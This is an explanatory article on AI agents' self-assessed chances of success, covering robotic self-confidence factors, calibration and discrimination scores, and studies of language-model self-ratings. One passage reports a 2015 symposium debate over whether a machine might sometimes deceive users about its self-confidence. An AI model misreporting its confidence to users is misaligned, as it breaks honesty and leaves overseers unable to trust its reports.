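# How AI agents estimate their own chances of success before, during and after a task

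## What an agent's confidence in itself means and how it is scored

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by repeatedly acting and observing the results. Examples include the software that controls a delivery robot and a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands until a program works. People who give an agent a task want to know how likely it is to succeed. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to get that estimate from the agent itself before it starts, while it works and after it stops. In robotics, they usually compute the estimate from the model of the world that the agent uses to plan. With language models, they mostly ask the model to write out a probability.

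*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an engineer wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before the agent writes any code, a second agent, built on the same language model, looks through the project and estimates a 72% chance of success, because the error message clearly identifies the problem and the fix follows patterns already in the code. Partway through, a monitoring agent looks at the work so far and estimates 78%. A reviewing agent then reads the finished patch, calls it "a correct and complete fix" and estimates 92%. Another agent, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

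One failure cannot show that the four estimates were wrong. If an agent's 92% ratings are accurate, about one in twelve of the patches that get them will still fail, and this patch may have been one of those. The error can only be seen across many tasks. Over 100 tasks, reviewing agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches an average 73% chance of working, but 35% of them worked.

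### Self-confidence and the competency standard

Roboticists use the term *machine self-confidence* for an agent's own estimate of its ability to complete an assigned task to a stated standard. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) requires this estimate to account for uncertainty in the agent's knowledge of the world, in its own state, and in its reasoning and execution. A delivery robot, for example, might have an outdated map, a faulty battery reading, or a route planner that ran out of computing time before it found a good route, and any one of these alone can make a delivery fail.

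Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, want a robot's self-confidence to work like the error estimate from a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving object from noisy sensor readings. The filter computes a position and how far off that position is likely to be. Engineers can rely on the error estimate because they can check it against simulations in which they know the true position. They could rely on a robot's self-confidence in the same way if someone had checked it too.

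An agent's confidence in itself is relative to a stated standard. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) defines self-confidence as perceived competency to execute tasks "within desired parameters", which somebody has to choose. A *competency standard* is the minimum result or behaviour that an evaluator demands of the agent. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The paper's candidate standards include the delivery time, the rate of successful deliveries, the acceptable fraction of damaged doughnuts and the number of police tickets. The evaluator might be a dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, a city official, a separate piece of monitoring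 software or the agent itself.

A truck's confidence in itself depends on the standard for success. If the dispatcher halves the allowed time, the same truck on the same roads should report lower confidence. The standard is simpler in the coding case because the tests either pass or fail, which is one reason so much of the evidence on language model agents comes from programming.

An agent can also report its confidence as something other than a probability. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017), a survey of ways to help people trust autonomous systems appropriately, describes Matthew Aitken's proposal for scoring an agent's confidence that it will achieve its mission's objectives. The scale runs from −1 (a complete lack of confidence) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 meaning total uncertainty. A dispatcher may find this scale easy to read,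 but nobody can check a score of 0.4 by counting successes, because the score doesn't give the probability of a definite event.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a course of action

Research on language models began with a narrower question. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", which is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a given question correctly. A typical example is "What is the capital of France?" The model either can or cannot answer this, and no outside event between the question and the answer will change that.

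Kaddour and colleagues extend the idea to agents under the name P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". They write it as

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

where t is the task, M is the underlying language model and I is the information available at the moment of asking. The event is now a whole *trajectory*, the full sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt at a task. A model may know every fact that a repair requires and still edit the wrong file, or misread a test result and stop too early. Small risks add up, too. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time. Real agents often do recover, which makes P(IS) harder to work out than a simple product.

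Estimates of the chance of success on the same task can properly differ because each depends on the evidence available, which is the I in the formula. The agent that said 72% had the task description and the project's files. The one that said 78% also had a partial trajectory, and the reviewers had a finished patch. A change from 72% to 92% is therefore not in itself inconsistent.

By contrast, the two reviewers behind the drop from 92% to 85% saw the same patch but had different instructions. One had to judge whether the patch was correct, and the other had to look for faults. The stated number changed with the wording of the request, which the formula does not represent.

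The word "I" is also used loosely in this work. The assessing agent shares a language model with the agent that does the task, but it is a separate run with its own instructions. Kaddour and colleagues chose this set-up so that differences between the estimates would come from the information available, not from one model being more capable than another. The estimate is therefore a forecast about agents of the same kind, which is a little weaker than introspection.

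### Before, during and after

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) sorts a robot's self-assessments by when they happen, following a US Office of Naval Research programme announcement. The robotics literature calls an assessment made before the task *a priori*, one made during it *in situ*, and one made after it *post hoc* or *a posteriori*.

Before the task, the agent estimates whether it will succeed if it tries. Frasca and colleagues imagine a rescuer asking a robot whether it can get into a partly collapsed building. The answer helps the rescuer decide whether to send this robot, another one or nobody. An estimate at this point comes before any work has been wasted, but it rests on less evidence than one made during or after the task.

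During the task, the agent estimates whether it is still on track to succeed. The robot has reached a door that will not open, and the rescuer needs to know whether to wait or suggest another way in. A new estimate is useful because the first one can become outdated. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) lists changes in the environment, changes in the task and interactions with other agents among the causes.

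After the task, the agent judges whether it did what it was supposed to do. Often nobody has checked the result yet, so this judgement is the only evidence available. The person in charge uses it to decide whether to accept the work or send it back. Frasca and colleagues add that the robot can also use it to update its success probabilities, so that its next estimate is based on better figures.

During a task, an agent can be asked how confident it is about more than one thing. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that take both images and text, each controlling an agent in simulated indoor scenes. At every round, the agent had to report which of the task's requirements currently held, what its latest action had changed, and which requirements it would have met by the end, and give its confidence in each report.

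That confidence is the probability that the agent's report is right, not the probability that the agent will succeed. An agent that is 90% sure it will meet exactly two of three requirements is predicting its own failure with high confidence. Kaddour and colleagues ask for the probability of success, so the same forecast would appear in their data as a low number. The figures from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

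### From expert ratings to agents that state a number

Machine self-confidence took shape as a research topic in November 2015, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium called "Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems" in Arlington, Virginia. People were moving from operating machines to supervising them, and a supervisor who no longer steers needs another way to learn what the machine can do. In its announcement, AAAI (2015) described self-confidence as a holistic assessment that goes beyond the probabilities of modelled outcomes. The reasoning is sound, because a calculated 95% chance of arrival means very little if the robot's map is wrong.

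The meeting was small, and AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* lists eight papers, on subjects as varied as bin-picking robots, adaptive flight control and language understanding. According to *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* (Ahmed, Bello and colleagues, 2016), participants agreed that self-confidence could be a useful shortcut to trust. They then debated whether a machine should always report its self-confidence honestly or whether deceiving the user might sometimes do good. Ahmed, Bello and colleagues concluded that work in the field had barely begun.

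Two of the organisers, Andrew Hutchins and Mary Cummings of Duke University, published one of the first concrete schemes that same year with two co-authors. As Israelsen and colleagues described it in 2018, human experts evaluated a system's capabilities and encoded by hand where and when these might fail. Israelsen and Ahmed point out a drawback of this approach, which is that an expert had to assign values in advance for every scenario the system might meet. Nobody can list all of those scenarios for a machine that works outdoors. The values also express the expert's confidence in the machine, which is useful but different from the machine's confidence in itself.

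Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, including Aitken, Brett Israelsen and Nisar Ahmed, set out to automate the rating. Their framework splits self-confidence into five factors, such as the quality of the agent's plan, and assesses each one separately using quantities that the planning software already produces.

Language model agents came later. Most have no explicit planning model from which to compute such factors, but they can say in plain words how likely they are to succeed, and researchers took P(IK) as their starting point. The two literatures have had little contact. Kaddour and colleagues cite none of the robotics work described here, while Yang and colleagues are unusual in drawing on both. The language model approach loses a distinction that roboticists had wanted from the beginning, because a stated probability of 72% does not separate doubt about the world from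 doubt about the plan.

### Scoring the estimates

An agent's high confidence is not evidence that the confidence is justified. In their 2024 paper, Israelsen and colleagues distinguish an agent's perceived competency from its actual competency. They compare the gap to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate themselves. Having an outside evaluator set the standard for success helps a little, because the agent cannot change it. But the agent still estimates its chances from its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. Its estimates can be checked by collecting many of them and comparing them with the outcomes.

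Researchers mostly use four scores to evaluate an agent's confidence. Each requires the agent's stated probability of success on every task and the task's outcome, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Overconfidence* is an agent's mean predicted chance of success minus its *base rate*, the share of tasks it completes. A negative value means that the agent underestimates its chances on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, an agent might give half its tasks a 0.9 chance of success and complete 70% of them, then give the other half a 0.3 chance and complete 50%. Its mean prediction and base rate are both 0.6, so its overconfidence is zero, even though its predictions are 0.2 too high for the first half and 0.2 too low for the second.

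*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, catches that case. It measures *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the tasks rated around 0.7, about 70% should succeed. The usual method sorts the estimates into bins, ten of equal width in the version that Yang and colleagues use, and computes

ECE = Σ w_b · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here conf(b) is the average estimate in bin b, acc(b) is the share of the tasks in that bin that succeeded (in Yang and colleagues' case, the share of reports that were right), and w_b is the bin's share of all estimates. A perfect ECE is 0, and the agent with the cancelling errors has an ECE of 0.2.

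The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. It is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. Israelsen and colleagues stress that a good Brier score does not mean an agent is good at its tasks. For example, an agent that fails every task and predicts a 0 probability of success each time scores perfectly.

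*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures *discrimination*, the ability to give successes higher estimates than failures. It is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the estimates matters, so an agent whose estimates all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 can still reach 1.

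Suppose an agent rates ten tasks 0.8 each and completes three. Its overconfidence is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. All the estimates fall into one bin, so the ECE is the same gap, 0.5. For the Brier score, each of the three successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the seven failures contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 4.6, and dividing by ten gives 0.46. All 21 pairs of a success and a failure are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

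Now suppose the agent rates every task 0.3, the base rate. Overconfidence and ECE both fall to zero, so by the usual measure the agent is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score falls to 0.21, the lowest that any single rating applied to all ten tasks can reach. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the 21 pairs of one success and one failure are still tied, so the ratings still don't indicate which three tasks will succeed.

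A different agent might rate the three successes 0.9 and the seven failures 0.7. It is badly overconfident, and its ECE is slightly worse than the first agent's. But it rated every success above every failure, so replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.7 with 0 makes it perfect on all four scores.

| Ratings of ten tasks, three of which succeed | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
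| All ten 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| All ten 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Successes 0.9, failures 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Successes 1, failures 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

McGinley and Ahmed describe a points system for deciding whether to send out a delivery truck, which can show how much each kind of improvement helps someone who acts on the ratings. A successful delivery scores 1, a failed one scores −1 and keeping the truck at home scores −0.25, so sending the truck is the better choice when the chance of success is above 0.375. If all ten deliveries are rated 0.8, a supervisor who trusts the ratings sends every truck and scores −4, because only three deliveries succeed. If all ten are rated 0.3, the supervisor keeps every truck at home and scores −2.5. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.7 order the deliveries perfectly, but they are all above the threshold, so the supervisor sends every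 truck and scores −4 again. Only the relabelled ratings produce a positive score, 1.25. In this example, calibration alone reduced the loss, and discrimination raised the score above zero only when the ratings were also calibrated.

Fixing calibration is routine. Yang and colleagues did it for all eight of their models with a two-parameter formula,

q′ = σ(a · logit(q) + b), with a ≥ 0

which converts a stated confidence q to log-odds, stretches and shifts it, and converts it back to a probability. Since a is never negative, a higher confidence cannot end up below a lower one. They fitted the formula on some tasks and tested it on others, and ECE fell for every model and every type of report. Kaddour and colleagues got a similar result with Platt scaling, a standard correction of the same family, which took the ECE of one model's patch reviews from 0.42 to 0.01.

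One of Yang and colleagues' results is a real example close to the row of 0.3s. After each action, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had to judge whether it had moved the task forward, made no difference or set it back. The model's raw confidence barely separated right judgements from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.53. After the correction, all of its confidence values fell in a single bin, very near its actual accuracy, so the ECE was only 0.03%. A reader who saw only the ECE would overestimate how useful these confidence values are.

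To raise its AUROC, an agent needs new evidence about the individual task, such as the result of a test it had not run, or a better way of weighing the evidence it already has. A formula applied to the finished confidence scores can't supply either. Such a formula can correct calibration, but only while new tasks resemble the ones used to fit it. If the agent that rates everything 0.3 moves on to harder tasks and completes one in ten, its ECE rises back to 0.2.

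## The factors behind self-confidence and the stage at which each can be known

A dispatcher who learns that a delivery truck has a 30% chance of success can hold it back, but can't tell from that number how to improve the odds. A new map or a faster computer might help, but neither would make dangerous roads safe.

The Colorado group designed the Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework (FaMSeC) to separate the possible causes of a low estimate. Israelsen and Ahmed trace its five factors to a 2016 paper by Aitken and colleagues. Israelsen and colleagues give the fullest account of the factors in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, with the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang as the running example.

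FaMSeC scores the main parts of an agent's decision-making instead of listing every assumption behind the agent and having it check each one as it works. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that such checking would scale, because a complex agent rests on a huge number of assumptions and checking them all could take more computing than the agent's actual decisions. A broken assumption also doesn't always mean failure, since the truck could still succeed if the gang's motorcycles broke down.

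### How the truck plans

The truck plans with a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a task. It lists the states the truck and the gang can be in, the actions the truck can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. In one version of the example, the truck loses 100 points for every step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination.

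An algorithm called a *solver* then looks for a *policy*, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. It seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward, but on a large road network it can't examine every possibility, so it approximates. The truck's solver is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures from the current state. It tends to find better policies when it simulates more futures.

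Four of FaMSeC's five factors each correspond to something that can go wrong: the rewards may not reflect what the dispatcher wants, the probabilities may not match the real roads, the solver may produce a poor policy, and even the best policy may fail against the gang. The fifth factor draws on the agent's record.

### The five factors

*Alignment with user intent* is how well the agent has understood what the user wants and turned it into the right planning problem. An evaluator could compare the agent's ranking of routes with the user's. If the dispatcher prefers a late delivery to a lost one but the truck's rewards favour speed, this factor should be low.

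*Validity of the model and data* concerns whether the agent's model represents the real world well enough. The agent compares the model's predictions with its own observations and requires a minimum goodness of fit.

*Solver quality* measures whether the solver's shortcuts are acceptable for this task, assuming the model is correct. It compares the solver's solution with a minimum standard. In practice, Israelsen and colleagues base that standard on the results they would expect from a slower, more powerful "trusted" solver.

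*Expected outcome* compares the range of results that the policy is likely to produce with the results that the evaluator requires. It matters because an agent with a perfect model and the best possible policy can still be unlikely to succeed.

*Past experience* is the evidence about the current task from earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks, including attempts by other agents. The standard for this factor is a threshold for how much old experience should count towards a new task.

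Israelsen and colleagues describe five changes to the delivery job and the direction in which the factors should move in response. These are requirements for a good indicator, and they work out detailed formulas for only two of the five.

In one scenario, the truck attempts the job for the first time with rewards that match the supervisor's preferences exactly. The alignment factor should be high, and the past experience factor should be low because the truck has no record. In another, the truck has already done badly on the same roads and the supervisor's wishes are uncertain. Both factors should be low, past experience because of the bad record and alignment because the software that translates the supervisor's instructions into rewards may make mistakes. The past experience factor is therefore low in both scenarios, although a supervisor might reasonably give a chance only to the truck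 with no record.

Dividing time and space more finely in the truck's model should raise the model's validity. But this gives the solver more to search, so solver quality may fall unless the solver gets more computing time. Running more simulations should raise solver quality, and the better policy may also improve the expected outcome.

In the last scenario, the truck stays the same, but the supervisor makes the job harder by adding a compulsory stop on the way. The expected outcome should be lower when the stop is further from the destination or the time limit is shorter.

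### What the agent achieves and how it achieves it

Israelsen and colleagues divide competency into *what* an agent achieves and *how* it achieves it. Expected outcome covers the "what", and the other four factors cover the "how".

The "what" is the expected outcome, such as a forecast that the truck will probably arrive. It can also include the truck's behaviour on the road, since a supervisor might demand that the truck always stay at least four junctions away from the gang. The "how" covers the way the forecast is produced, including the model and the solver, and so the reasons to believe it.

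Israelsen and colleagues therefore distinguish machine self-confidence from the probability of success, noting that a high probability of success may be a high probability of barely succeeding. For example, two trucks might each have a 95% chance of arriving on time, but one usually arrives with an hour to spare and the other with a minute. A small error in the traffic model could ruin the second truck's chances and hardly affect the first's.

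### Why two factors are easier to compute than the others

Expected outcome and solver quality have working formulas, both of which compare distributions of results from simulated runs. Israelsen and Ahmed call these factors "downstream" because they concern the late steps of the agent's decision-making. They developed the formulas assuming that everything "upstream" was ideal, meaning that the agent had understood the user perfectly and its model described the task perfectly. A truck can therefore score well on both factors even if its map is old, because the formulas don't check the map's accuracy.

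The upstream factors are harder to compute because they concern choices that people made before the solver started. Rewards and states encode a user's wishes and a designer's judgement, and an agent has few numbers of its own to check them against.

Model validity is the most tractable of the three. Israelsen and colleagues report that Nicholas Conlon and colleagues have used a version of it with mobile robots that explore changing environments. If the truck keeps a log of where it went and what happened, statisticians can work out how well its model explains that log. Established tests exist for models with explicit transition probabilities. Testing models that exist only as a simulator or a neural network, which are common in large tasks, is still an open problem.

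Even the established tests require a log, so a truck can't run one before its first delivery on a new road network. Designers could check in advance whether the model has properties needed for safe planning, such as a sequence of actions that reaches the destination with at least a minimum probability. But a model can pass this check and still be wrong about the roads.

Israelsen and colleagues divide user intent into two problems, *coverage* and *correctness*. Coverage is whether the agent's description of the task includes everything that matters to the user, and correctness is whether the agent's preferences within that description match the user's. Suppose the bakery wants its doughnuts to arrive undamaged. If the truck's model has no variable for damage, coverage is incomplete, and adjusting the existing rewards can't properly fix it. If the model includes damage but the penalty for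 it is too small, coverage is fine but correctness is poor.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, gives researchers a starting point for assessing correctness. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for assessing coverage, but they set out conditions for one. A coverage score should rise when designers add a relevant variable and stay the same when they merely describe the same task in different terms. The second condition is hard to meet because every task has infinitely many equivalent descriptions.

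Past experience is also difficult to account for because the agent's model may have no way to represent useful lessons. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that fuel becomes expensive and the gang changes its habits, either giving up chases after a fixed number of steps or waiting in ambush where escape is hard. The truck's designers didn't foresee this, but the truck might learn of it from its other jobs or from another company's trucks. It would then have to work out how much an ambush in one town should change its estimate of the risk in another, and FaMSeC has no formula for that.

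### What the agent can know at each stage

Israelsen and Ahmed describe the five factors as mainly for assessment before a task. Israelsen and colleagues argue that the same factors can also be used during and after it, with different data. Before the task, the agent estimates expected outcome and solver quality from runs it simulates with its own model. Once the truck is moving, the agent can compare those simulations with a record of real events. It doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment at every step, because it can use a measure called the surprise index to detect when events have become improbable under its model.

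The last column of the table is the author's comparison with the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. No source makes this comparison.

| Factor | Before | During | After | What a language model coding agent has in hand (author's comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | The planning problem and the user's stated preferences | The same, plus any new instructions | The same, plus the user's feedback | The task description, at all three stages |
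| Validity of model and data | No test against data before a first run; logs of earlier runs if they exist | Predictions against observations so far | Predictions against the full log | Before: the project's files, without permission to run code. During: the results in the partial trajectory. After: the changed files |
| Solver quality | Simulated results against those expected of a trusted solver | Real record so far against expected results | Full record against expected results | Before: no attempt to examine. During: the partial trajectory. After: the finished patch |
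| Expected outcome | Simulated results against the standard | New simulations from the current state, plus the real record so far | The actual result against the standard | No simulations; a stated probability at each stage |
| Past experience | Outcomes of earlier tasks, if any | The same, plus news from other agents | This task's outcome joins the record | No record of its earlier successes and failures |

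Validity and past experience can change at different stages of a task. The model's predictions about the roads can be checked partway through a delivery, so validity can rise or fall while the truck is still driving. Past experience, the truck's record of successes and failures, grows only once the outcome of the delivery is known.

Real records don't depend on the agent's own model, which may be wrong. But each run gives only one outcome. A truck that completes a delivery once may have been lucky, while a simulation can repeat the same delivery 10,000 times.

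Above all, the coding agents lack a record of their own results. Kaddour and colleagues didn't tell the agent that judged a finished patch whether earlier patches had worked. If it had known how few had worked, it would have had a strong reason to lower its estimates.

### Combining the factors

The simplest way to report the five factors is to list them all. A supervisor in a hurry may want one number. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the lowest factor could serve as a summary, though they describe any such summary as still largely notional.

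A single number can hide the reason for a poor forecast. In one example, a truck had to cross a road network with several escape routes, and a good policy gave it a reasonable chance of success. In one version, the solver stopped before it finished working out a policy, and every simulated delivery ended with a negative total reward. The expected outcome was −1, the lowest possible score. This forecast was correct for that policy, but a supervisor who saw only the −1 might have concluded that the roads were impassable, when the solver just needed more computing time. A low solver quality score alongside the −1 would have pointed to the real cause.

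The factors also depend on one another in one direction only. A forecast of the outcome can be trusted only if the solver is good, but a forecast of a poor outcome is no reason to doubt the solver's score. Both scores depend on the model, so if a truck's map is doubtful, a high expected outcome means little, and averaging the scores would hide this.

Reporting the lowest factor avoids this problem but creates others. In the current formulas, expected outcome runs from −1 to 1 and solver quality from 0 to 2, so they need a common scale before they can be compared. A new truck also has no past experience, so the rule would give its first delivery low confidence, however easy the delivery is.

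Kaddour and colleagues tried a similar rule on language models, taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the task. Compared with using only the estimate made after the task, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The agents were overconfident, so a rule that can only lower their estimates would probably improve calibration even if the lower estimate contained no extra information.

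### Asking a language model for several self-ratings

Most language models can't compute FaMSeC's factors, but researchers can ask them about more than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took six questions from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate their situation. Three concern competence: how much effort the task took, how well the model understood it and how able the model was to do it. The other three concern feeling: pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals.

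Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics and understanding people. Each domain had a standard set and a hard set, each with about 400 questions. After every answer, the model rated all six dimensions and then its confidence, using a scale from 1 to 10. Confidence came last so that it wouldn't influence the other ratings. The researchers didn't define the terms, and they reversed the effort scale for the analysis because high effort should be associated with failure.

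Effort and ability were usually the best predictors of whether an answer was wrong. The table gives the average gain in AUROC when Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced confidence with the best single rating.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Open-source | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |

These gains are somewhat overstated because the best rating was chosen after the results were known. Confidence was one of the candidates, so the best rating could never do worse than confidence alone. Someone who had to choose a rating in advance would gain less. Still, effort and ability were the best ratings for most of the models, which would be unlikely if the gains were only luck.

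The advantage also shrinks when researchers ask for confidence more carefully. On a subset of the tasks, GPT 5.2 mini's confidence matched its ability rating, with an AUROC of 0.89, when the model had to give four possible answers and a confidence for each. For the two open-source models in this test, effort still did much better than confidence under every prompt.

The ratings about feelings predicted little on their own. Averaging all seven ratings gave an AUROC 0.07 to 0.12 lower than using confidence alone. A statistical model that learned to weight the ratings did better than confidence alone, by 0.05 for proprietary models on standard tasks and by as much as 0.17 for open-source models on hard ones. But it can learn the weights only from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

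The best question to ask also depends on the task. Asking about effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while questions about ability or confidence more often worked best for tasks that mainly require recalling facts. This makes sense because a model can recall a wrong date as easily as the right one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked models to reflect before answering and let them decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 35.2% of its answers right after reflecting on confidence, 39.4% after reflecting on effort and 41.5% after reflecting on confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 52.4% to at most 53.2%. Gemini's ratings before answering helped predict its errors, but it made little use of them when deciding whether to decline.

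Two results suggest that effort ratings reflect more than how hard a question looks. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still helped to predict errors after the researchers controlled for the length of the question and answer and, separately, for an outside rating of difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that the models observe their own workings, and the ratings can be useful even if the models don't.

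In the author's comparison, these ratings are much less specific than FaMSeC's factors. An engineer can respond to a low solver quality by improving the solver or giving it more time, but a low ability rating doesn't identify any part of the system to fix. The study also used questions with single answers, so it doesn't show whether effort would predict failure as well over a long trajectory of actions.

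### Self-ratings that describe the model in general

Ratings of a model's general ability have done much worse. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire that measures how capable people feel of coping with difficulties. It has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models filled it in without doing any task first, and also after answering three mathematics questions, answering three common-sense questions or summarising three texts.

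The average total was 23.58, compared with a human norm of 29.55. The answers were stable, with 95% of the item scores identical over three repetitions, but the totals didn't reliably track performance. All ten models answered every mathematics question correctly, yet their totals afterwards ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. On the summaries, where the models did make mistakes, Grok 4 again had the highest total, although it missed details in at least one of the easier, non-medical texts.

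This was a weak test of whether the ratings track performance. Each task had three questions, and scores were perfect on two of the three tasks, so performance varied little. The statements also assume a human respondent who makes an effort and stays calm under pressure. Qwen3-30B gave itself the minimum total of 10 when it had no task, explaining for one item that "effort" did not apply to it. After the mathematics questions, its total was 30. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scale measures a model's style of communication more than its competence.

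The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked about the answer the model had just given, so the rating could be lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. The self-efficacy scale covers coping in general, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 gave the same total after every task, so their totals can't be used to tell which tasks they failed.

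The totals were not completely stable. When Jackson and colleagues asked models whether they were sure of their ratings, most revisions were downward. Gemma 3 27B lowered its post-summary total from 21 to 10 over three such follow-ups, although it had received no feedback on its work.

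## Before the task: estimating the outcome by simulation

Before the doughnut truck leaves, it can simulate the delivery thousands of times using its planning model, which already gives the probability of each result of each action. Outcome assessment and solver quality, the two FaMSeC factors with working formulas, both use these simulated runs.

### What the expected reward leaves out

Each state in the truck's Markov decision process is a pair of positions, one for the truck and one for the gang. A road network with 13 intersections has 169 such pairs, and one with 45 has 2,025. The truck can go straight, turn, go back or stay. In some of the experiments described below, it reaches its intended intersection only 70% of the time and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.

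"Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there. This makes a run easy to simulate. The program looks up the policy's action for the current state, draws the next state at random using the model's probabilities, adds the reward, and repeats until the delivery ends.

The solver searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

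V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its face value.

The solver maximises V, the expected total reward, but V alone is not enough to measure the truck's chances. Israelsen and colleagues give two reasons in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. First, an average hides the spread of results. A truck that always earns 10 points has the same expected total as one that earns 25 half the time and loses 5 the other half. Second, the scale is arbitrary. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the truck drives exactly as before, but its expected total is ten times as large. Designers often adjust rewards repeatedly until the agent behaves sensibly, so a dispatcher may be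 unable to interpret an expected total of 400.

### Scoring the simulated results

Outcome assessment compares the whole range of simulated results with a standard that comes from outside the planner. The agent runs its policy many times from the same starting position and records a result z for each run, such as the total reward without discounting. The evaluator chooses a minimum acceptable result, z\*. The agent then calculates two averages over all the runs:

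- the *upper partial moment* (UPM), the average amount by which results exceed z\*, counting any run that falls short as zero
- the *lower partial moment* (LPM), the average amount by which results fall short of z\*, counting any run that meets it as zero.

The outcome score combines them:

I_O = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. The general formula has a parameter k that sets how sensitive the score is to the ratio of UPM to LPM, and here k = 1.

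Suppose that z\* is 0 and the truck earns 25 or loses 5 with equal probability. The UPM is 12.5 and the LPM is 2.5, so their ratio is 5 and I_O is 10/15, or 2/3. Although the plain odds of success are even, I_O is well above zero because the successes exceed the standard by much more than the failures fall short of it.

Israelsen and colleagues took the ratio from finance, where analysts use it to judge investments by their gains and losses relative to a target. They wanted a score that suited how people think about risk. According to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people judge a result as a gain or loss from a reference point. In this ratio, the reference point is z\*.

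UPM minus LPM is the average result minus the standard, z\*, so I_O is positive exactly when the average exceeds the standard. The denominator is the average distance from z\* in either direction, so the same average gives a score closer to zero when the results are more spread out.

Israelsen and colleagues would like a policy with a higher expected reward to always get a higher score, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A truck that earns 1 point every time gets a perfect score of 1, while the truck that earns 25 points or loses 5 averages 10 points but scores only 2/3. This is arguably right for a measure of confidence, because the truck with the lower average never misses the standard.

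Very different prospects can also share a score. Every row of this table has a ratio of 5.

| Possible results, with z\* = 0 | Chance of meeting the standard | I_O |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or −5, equally likely | 50% | 0.67 |
| 250 or −50, equally likely | 50% | 0.67 |
| 225 in one run out of ten, otherwise −5 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 5 in nine runs out of ten, otherwise −9 | 90% | 0.67 |

A bakery that would lose its contract after one failed delivery needs to know which row it is in. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest remedies, such as squaring the distances from z\* before averaging them. Squaring would give different scores to rows with different odds, but the top two rows would still score the same, because multiplying every result by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. They also suggest calculating the score for several values of z\*, which would distinguish those two rows.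 With z\* at 30, the truck in the top row never succeeds, while the truck in the second row succeeds half the time.

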